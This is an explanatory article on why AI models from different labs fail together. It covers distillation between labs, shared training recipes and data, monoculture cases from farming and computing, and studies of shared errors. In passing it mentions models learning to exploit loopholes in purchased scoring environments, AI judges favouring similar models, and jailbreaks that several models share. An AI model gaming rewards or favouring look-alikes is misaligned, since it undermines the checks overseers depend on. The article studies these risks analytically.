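# Imitation between AI labs and correlated failures across frontier models

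## What is a correlated failure, and why might copying between AI labs cause one?

A correlated failure happens when two or more systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This matters when people rely on one system to catch another's mistakes. In AI, the concern is with frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and they often imitate one another. A lab that reproduces a rival's advance soon after it appears is called a fast follower.

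Imitation is common in every industry and often benefits customers, but a lab that copies a feature may also copy a flaw. If that happens, a bank that buys a second lab's model to check the first model's work gets less protection than it might expect, because both models could make the same mistake.

### What a lab can copy

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In the later stages, called post-training, developers use worked examples and reward to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training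 and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining. A post-training recipe is probably easier to imitate than a pretraining run, which a rival would have to pay for again.

The most direct form of copying is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student's developers don't need access to the teacher's inner workings. Unless someone filters out the teacher's wrong answers, the student will learn from them as readily as from the right ones. Similar pretraining data is less clearly a result of copying, because every major lab draws heavily on the public internet and two labs can end up with much the same text independently.

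### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Suppose a company runs two AI checkers over the same computer code, and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose instead that the misses have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that a miss by one checker carries no information about the other and 1 means that the two always miss the same errors. For two checkers with the same miss rate p and a correlation r between their misses,

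chance that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p).

The term p² is the probability that both checkers miss an error if they fail independently. The other term is the increase due to correlation. It multiplies p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p, by the correlation to give the part of that variance the two checkers share. With the numbers above, the sum is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so 5.5% of the errors get past both checkers, more than five times the 1% expected if they failed independently.

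The second checker still helps, but it catches fewer than half of the errors that the first one misses, compared with nine in ten if their failures were independent. Multiplying failure rates is even more misleading when each component is very reliable on its own. If each checker misses only 1% of errors and the correlation stays at 0.5, both miss about 0.5%, which is some fifty times the 0.01% that multiplication gives.

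Adding more checkers quickly reduces missed errors only if the checkers fail independently. Their failure rates then multiply, so three checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss one in a thousand. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe how correlated failures affect the people being classified. If several lenders' models misclassify the same people, an applicant who is turned down by one lender and tries the others has closer to one chance at a loan than several.

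The *International AI Safety Report* recommends that developers protect AI systems with several layers of safeguards, which engineers call defence-in-depth. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that the reliability of this approach depends on the assumption that separate components fail under different conditions.

A correlation between models' errors does not by itself show copying. Some errors are hard for any checker to see, so independent checkers will miss them together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o (a model from 2024), Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those figures cannot go into the formula above, which needs hits and misses, because they are based on the signed gap between each forecast and the outcome. The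 same outcome also enters every model's error, so even forecasters who had copied nothing from one another could show a sizeable correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* offers overlapping training data, similar post-training and a common basic architecture as possible explanations, and only some of that is imitation. As *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues, a claim that models agree "too much" has meaning only against a null model, an assumption about what independent models would do.

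### Monoculture in corn and in computers

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one weakness affects many of them. The word comes from farming, where the standard example of the danger is American corn. In 1970 a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, destroyed about 16% of the US crop, a loss of about $8 billion in current terms according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*.

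The cause was a gene that breeders used to save labour. Producers of hybrid seed have to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves, and plants with this gene had no viable pollen. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) explains that the gene also made plants more susceptible to one race of the fungus, an effect breeders discovered only later. By then the trait was widespread. It dates from the 1940s, spread through elite breeding lines during the 1960s and was in almost all US hybrid corn by 1970, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*, a genetic study of the fungus and its relatives.

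In the spring of 1970, the University of Illinois scientist Art Hooker warned that American corn hybrids came from many different parent lines and varied accordingly, but that their cytoplasm, the part of the cell that carries this gene, was "essentially uniform" (reprinted in AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*). The National Research Council makes the more general point that a uniform crop may be perfectly healthy, while quite dissimilar plants can share one fatal trait. A single blight virtually wiped out American chestnuts even though they were genetically varied, but the Council calls such cases unusual. Likewise, a score of how alike two AI models are overall may be a poor guide to whether they will fail together.

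*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* treats the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful advance. It disputes the account often given in textbooks, that the epidemic was a catastrophic mistake by breeders who did not grasp the dangers of uniformity. The paper's reading is also worrying, because it implies that a whole industry can acquire a common weakness by adopting something that works, without anyone acting foolishly. However, the epidemic lasted only a year, and seed producers were able to return to the old method of removing the tassels by hand.

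Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied the farming comparison to computers. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so a worm that could infect one Windows machine could infect nearly all of them. Their central distinction is between spare copies and real variety. A backup server protects against a random fault such as a broken disk, but not against an attack on a flaw that both servers have. Protecting against such an attack requires different kinds of machines. They proposed that no operating system should exceed half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

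*CyberInsecurity* was partly partisan, since its publisher was a trade association that had criticised Microsoft throughout the antitrust proceedings of the 1990s, and it argues from principle and a few notorious worms more than from measurement. Geer lost his job as a security company's technology chief after it came out. But CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports a partial concession by Microsoft, which announced in March 2006 that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to add diversity as a defence against viruses and worms. One vendor can evidently add variety to its own product. AI raises the question of whether products from several vendors can lack variety, because the leading labs sell separate models and none of them has anything like the position Windows had in 2002.

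### The component-sharing hypothesis

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) brought the term "monoculture" into the study of automated decisions to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended it to different systems built in similar ways. They also proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: if deployed systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model, more people will be failed by every one of those systems.

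To test it, they needed a measure that would not simply penalise inaccurate systems. They divided the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than expected, and the two checkers above would score 5.5.

Their experiments used German credit records and US census data to compare models trained on the same examples with models trained on separate samples from the same source. Sharing examples generally, but not always, raised the rate at which the models failed together. Individual error rates were almost identical either way, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

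Sharing an underlying model gave less consistent results. In tests on photographs, systems trained from scratch, with no common base model, failed together most, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these systems had picked up the quirks of one small collection of celebrity photographs, while a base model trained on far more varied images protected the others. In tests on text, systems that left the common base unchanged failed together most, as expected, but a method that changed less than 0.1% of the base produced about as much joint failure as one that changed all of it. The amount two systems have in common seems to be a poor predictor of joint failure.

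These experiments date from 2022, used models that were small even then, and gave each system a different task (spotting earrings in one case, necklaces in another), so they provide little direct evidence about frontier models answering the same question. The hypothesis still has a plausible mechanism, which Cohen and colleagues state mathematically. For example, a rare group of qualified applicants might be missing from a dataset that several lenders use. Every model trained on those data may reject members of this group, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified applicants, yet each model can be highly accurate overall. Retraining on the same data with fresh randomness will not fix this gap, and only additional data will.

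There is also evidence that shared origins are not the main cause of correlation between models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) put AI agents into simulated financial markets and found that two high-capability models from different companies were more correlated than two low-capability models from the same company. If similarity comes mainly from capability, labs that never looked at one another's work might still produce models that fail together. The result does not rule out copying, since the strongest labs may also copy each other's methods the most, but similarity alone does not prove that copying took place.

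### Same answers, same mistakes, same weakness

Complaints that AI models are all becoming the same tend to run together claims that need different evidence.

Giving the same answers is the weakest sign of correlated failure, because two models can agree simply by both being right. If each is right 90% of the time, they will agree on at least 80% of questions that have one correct answer, even if they never err on the same question. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often their wrong answers matched.

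It is more serious when models give the same wrong answer. If two models name different wrong cities, a person who compares their answers will notice that something is off, but if both name the same wrong city, the person may take their agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

A shared exploitable weakness differs from shared ordinary mistakes because attackers search for it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Two models might get different exam questions wrong and still be vulnerable to the same jailbreak, much as one fungus killed a varied population of chestnuts. They might also make many of the same factual mistakes but have no jailbreak in common. The average correlation between their errors on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show whether they share a jailbreak, since attackers don't pick inputs at random.

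### What copying might spread

Imitation between labs could make every model safer. If one lab finds a better way to test for dangerous capabilities or to train a model to refuse harmful requests, its rivals can adopt the method. The *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which is some sign of common practice. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what safeguards they trigger. The count does not show who learned from whom, or whether the companies' actual safety practices are good.

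The opposing expectation is that labs copy one another's blind spots, so the whole field comes to miss the same things. Both expectations can be true of the same act of copying, as a variation on the two checkers shows. Suppose two independent models each miss 10% of errors, so that both miss 1%. Both labs then adopt a new training method that halves each model's miss rate to 5% but raises the correlation between their misses from 0 to 0.5. The chance that both miss an error rises to about 2.6%. Anyone who relies on one of these models is better off than before, but anyone who relies on the pair to check each other is worse off, and would be at any correlation above about 0.16.

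## What do AI labs copy from one another, and how quickly?

Labs copy one another's products and training methods, train on one another's model outputs, get data from the same sources and hire one another's staff. A lab that imitates a rival's product still builds its own version and makes its own mistakes, but training on a rival model's outputs (distillation) can pass on that model's mistakes. Copying takes anywhere from a single day to most of a year.

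### Product features

The speed of copying is easiest to measure for product features, because companies announce their launches. In December 2024 Google launched Deep Research, an agent that reads the web for several minutes and then writes a report with references. OpenAI launched a product with the same name in February 2025, the search company Perplexity followed within two weeks, and Anthropic had a version by April. Coding agents that run in the command line spread at about the same pace. Anthropic's Claude Code appeared in February 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI in April and Google's Gemini CLI in June. Memory, which lets a chatbot carry facts from one conversation into the next, took longer to spread. OpenAI began testing it in February 2024, Google added a version to Gemini that November, and Anthropic began bringing it to Claude in the second half of 2025.

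Launch dates alone don't show that one lab copied another. The two months between the launches is a short time to build a research agent, so OpenAI may well have started before Google's launch. Copying a feature also doesn't change the underlying model, although it can expose different models to the same risks, such as web pages written to mislead them.

### Training recipes and the spread of reasoning models

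A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and rivals had their own versions within months, even though OpenAI kept most of the method secret. OpenAI disclosed that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, but it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning.

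| Model | Lab | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google DeepMind | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Grok-3 mini | xAI | 19 February 2025 | 160 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

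DeepSeek then made imitation easier for everyone else. In January 2025 it released R1 as an open-weight model (anyone can download the trained parameters) with a paper explaining the recipe, so other labs no longer had to guess it. The core of the recipe is to reward the model for answers that a program can verify as correct, such as the result of a maths problem or code that passes tests.

Post-training techniques are now widely shared among AI labs, but labs still combine them differently. A comparison of published recipes in Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, places Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 closer to DeepSeek's R1 than to DeepSeek's later V4. Microsoft trained three specialists by reinforcement learning, trained one model on their written reasoning, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The Chinese lab Z.ai instead trained GLM-5 on reasoning,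 then agentic tasks, then general ability.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests several ways such knowledge could travel: researchers gossip, change jobs, or reconstruct a method from public hints. It also suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which the news that something is possible is enough to make other labs work hard on it. In a precedent from outside language models, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

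Labs that copy a method can also use less compute than the lab that introduced it. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, against perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. But even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need about three months for a new training run.

Sharing a training recipe doesn't transfer specific wrong answers, because each model learns from its own attempts. But labs that reward the same things could still end up with models that have the same bad habits, and these would be hard to distinguish from the results of more direct copying.

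### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that an outsider can't do this through an API, the interface through which companies sell access to a model, because the API doesn't expose the necessary information. Developers now train the student to predict the text that the teacher returns to their prompts.

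Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that developers use a teacher model's outputs mainly in an early stage of post-training, when the new model learns from worked examples based on roughly a million prompts. He says good prompts are often harder to get than good answers, and that developers particularly want the teacher's written-out reasoning because the data would be very hard to train on without it. Developers then go through a long process of generating more examples, filtering them and running extensive reinforcement learning.

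The student model can pick up traits its developers did not intend. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, and Lambert attributes this to training on text, which teaches the student any cluster of words that recurs in the teacher's outputs. A factual error about chemistry or tax law would spread the same way and be much harder to notice than a wrong name, which is harmless. The wrong name alone is not enough to infer how often such errors spread.

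Distillation works quickly and needs little data. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes an early case that reporters found by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. By November 2024, two months after o1-preview appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 o1 answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

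Larger student models acquire more of the teacher model's capability. Epoch AI cites the results of distilling R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into smaller Qwen models. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of teacher output can be enough for this kind of distillation. Epoch AI tentatively guesses from this and other patchy evidence that distillation lets a lab reach broad capabilities with several times less computing power, with larger savings on narrow ones. It doubts that this would make up for a rival's tenfold advantage in computing power.

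Lambert thinks the effect is shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside Zyphra, an AI lab that itself distils from other models, takes a similar view. It describes distillation as a cheap substitute for paying human experts, useful mostly for getting a model started before reinforcement learning produces the large gains.

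The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and a smaller one sometimes works better. Lambert notes that leading open projects have had a hard time switching to stronger teachers. This matters for correlated failure because two labs might share a teacher that neither built and that a search of only the current leading models would miss.

### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. By that count, MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three labs, for about 1%.

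The labs concentrated on what Claude was best at, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric for another model's reinforcement learning. A model trained this way could acquire Claude's standards, including its misjudgements, without copying any of its text. Lambert doubts that this had a substantial effect here, because so few samples were involved.

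Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The 24 hours cover only how soon MiniMax began collecting outputs, since a lab still has to train a model on them. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what is enough to distil R1.

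Anthropic says it identified each lab with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration by other companies, but it did not publish the underlying logs. It also has an obvious commercial interest, and it used the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the public reaction was sceptical. Commentators recalled that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That history makes it awkward for Anthropic to accuse others of copying, but it has no bearing on whether the 24,000 accounts existed.

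### The September 2026 advisory and the replies to it

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the same accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

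If the agencies are right, most of the leading Chinese labs have trained on several of the same American models. For example, the advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 among the sources for both DeepSeek and Moonshot. Shared sources could make two Chinese models resemble each other even if neither lab had looked at the other's work.

The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, appeared a month after R1. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the newer American models could have contributed to the updates, but not to the original R1 released in January 2025.

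A second dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Lambert thinks that was too little time for Fable 5 to have had much influence as a teacher. Both could be right, since Moonshot might have collected a lot of data from Fable 5 but had too little time to benefit much from it. Others have accused Moonshot too. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of copying from Anthropic, and Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made an allegation against it on 30 September.

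The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones that have disclosed distilling Chinese models. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

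The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate and widely used, for instance when a lab makes a small, cheap version of its own large model. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that the abuse is getting around an API's limits to obtain reasoning the developer meant to hide, and that people should call this abuse, not distillation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but distillation is not in itself illegal. A US official told Reuters that in talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

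Anonymous sources disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports. None of these sources is neutral. The technical evidence fits the second view better, because a lab that distils must still do most of its post-training.

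American developers also borrow from Chinese labs. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese open models. This is a closer tie than distillation through an API, because the product contains the borrowed model itself.

### Shared data and changes of employer

Labs' shared reliance on the public web is easiest to see in older models. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web, supplied 60% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 67% for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. Labs have since become much more secretive about their data, but the deals they sign are easier to follow. Google licensed the posts of the discussion site Reddit in February 2024, and OpenAI did so three months later. Lichtenberg mentions that Anthropic has faced a legal case over scraping the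 same site.

Distillation now also happens indirectly, through the web. People post chatbot answers online, so a lab that collects recent web pages will take in some of its rivals' outputs even if it doesn't intend to.

Labs also overlap because they buy from the same specialist suppliers. Scale AI prepared training data for OpenAI, Google and Meta at the same time before Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025. Labs now also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) includes purchased environments among the things Chinese labs get from the United States. If a supplier sells several labs the same environment and the scoring has a loophole, each lab's model may learn to exploit it.

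Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distil* argues that independent labs distil because they are short of good data, while labs inside large technology companies can draw on data from their other businesses. The agencies later named Alibaba, which is one of those large companies. If the agencies are right, even a lab with plenty of data can be tempted to distil.

Employees carry knowledge that never appears in a paper, including which experiments failed. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its new Superintelligence Labs. Roughly nine months later, in April 2026, it released Muse Spark. The model scored about one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released the month before, on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The hires probably helped, but Meta also has enormous computing resources, and we can't tell from one case how much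 each contributed. Epoch AI notes that staff move in both directions between rich and poor labs, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

### Benchmarks, and how far followers trail

Labs copy one another's goals as well as methods. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in August 2024, and Anthropic reported a score on it that October. Once customers compare models on a benchmark, every lab has a reason to train for it.

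When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by much more on a private software test than on a public one. On the public test, SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's model solved 74% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. DeepSeek may have trained towards the public benchmark, the problems may have leaked into its training data, or PortBench may test a skill in which DeepSeek's model is weaker.

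CAISI estimates the lag with a statistical model borrowed from school testing. It gives each AI model a capability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task from the results on all its benchmarks. A model has an even chance of solving a task when the two scores are equal. CAISI then looks up when American models first reached the same capability as the model being tested. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 is about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the gap appears to be only about two months.

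Other estimates differ for similar reasons. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute finds instead that the gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025 and has narrowed to four to seven.

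*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. It measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's parameters became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and the American model Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview. On public measures, open-weight models are roughly two to six months behind at release, and private tests suggest the lag is several months longer.

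The leading American labs are much closer to one another. Between 5 February and 8 April 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta each released a model that scores between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, and these differences are well within the margin of error. With gaps that small, release dates are almost no help in working out which lab learned from which, and several labs may have reached the same point by working in parallel.

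### What stays hidden, and what doesn't get copied

Labs rarely publish their training data, so outsiders infer copying from papers, leaks, odd habits such as a model calling itself by a rival's name, and accusations from companies whose logs outsiders can't see. This evidence is more likely to reveal copying by Chinese labs than by closed American ones, because Chinese labs publish many of their training methods and American companies watch for distillation and publicise it. If a closed American lab borrowed a method from a Chinese paper, or trained on the outputs of an open model running on its own machines, outsiders probably wouldn't find out.

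Skills don't transfer evenly either. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that when Kimi K3 appeared, it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, showed it well behind on hacking. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved full control, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. The public versions have safeguards against hacking requests, so anyone distilling them would have had few good examples to collect, which may partly explain the gap.

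Computing power can't be copied. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. MiniMax and Zhipu still each spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs. If copying had given them complete training recipes, they would have had far less to experiment on. Leading labs can also keep their strongest models to themselves, as several now do, which prevents rivals from distilling them.

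## Do models from different labs make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts?

Models from different labs make the same mistakes far more often than they would if they failed independently and their wrong answers were random. But some questions are hard for almost any model, and some wrong answers are more plausible than others. When researchers account for this, the excess shrinks, and on one of the two main datasets it nearly disappears. Researchers have not settled whether the similarity was never there or the correction hides it.

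### How often two wrong models pick the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They took most of their data from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, supplied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard supplied the answers of 71 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to 14,042 questions. Both sets of questions resemble school and university exams.

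HELM's questions have four options. Two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so random matches are rarer. If a share pₖ of the questions has k options, the expected rate is

chance of a match = Σ pₖ / (k − 1),

which comes to 0.127. The average pair scored 0.42. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than random choice would predict.

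For the third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and compared how far each model's ratings were from theirs. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Such ratings are subjective, so two models that both disagree with the human rater are not necessarily wrong.

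In one unusual case on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but separate training would hardly produce so close a match. Shared errors can apparently be evidence of an undisclosed connection between models.

They then used regression to find which features of a pair of models were associated with more matching. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. With the CVs, sharing a developer made no statistically clear difference.

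The weak point of the chance baseline is its assumption that models choose at random among the wrong answers. Exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, and some end up more tempting than others. Suppose that on each four-option question, one wrong option draws three-quarters of the wrong answers and the other two split the rest evenly. When two independent models both answered wrongly, they would then choose the same option 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the time, which is almost exactly what Kim and colleagues found on HELM. They acknowledge the problem, noting that some wrong answers are closer to the right one and some questions are harder.

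*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, though on only 46 graduate-level science questions. It shuffles which questions each model's wrong answers belong to, while preserving habits such as a preference for the option in a certain position. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still gave the same wrong answers as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than in the shuffled data. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 was in the same direction but not statistically significant, with only 12 questions that both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong. Shuffling rules out position preferences as the explanation, but the models may still have chosen the same wrong option because it was the most tempting.

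### Correcting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions, including those the models got right. They therefore had to remove the agreement that accuracy produces by itself. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, has the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

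A value of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, on questions with k options each,

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, the chance that both are right is 0.64, and the chance that both choose the same wrong option is 0.04/3. They should therefore agree on about 65% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28.

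An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different answers. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options instead of its single answer. If one model splits 51 to 49 between two options and another splits 49 to 51, their probabilities are nearly identical, although their top choices differ.

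Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with the models in its band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for accuracy. The pattern held within individual subjects and was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Excluding pairs from the same developer rules out a lab's own spin-off models as the cause, but not distillation between labs.

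They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. They worry mainly that people will rely more on AI to check AI just as the models' mistakes become more similar.

Both studies appeared in 2025 and mostly cover models from 2024 and earlier, many of them small and open-weight. On their own, they provide little evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

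### Newer models

In the broadest recent measurement, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within a core group of 15 models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of older benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark. The first figure is close to the 0.5 assumed for the two code checkers at the start.

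Correlations between pairs of models can fail to show how often a whole group is wrong together. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time on questions of four equally common kinds. In one case, all three models get the first kind wrong, and a different single model gets each of the other kinds wrong. In another case, a different pair of models gets each of the first three kinds wrong, and no model gets the fourth wrong. In both cases, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and never in the second.

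Real models look more like the first version. Chen found that all 67 models missed 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models implied that all 67 would miss about 2%. Because the 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, its margin of error runs from 3% to 8%.

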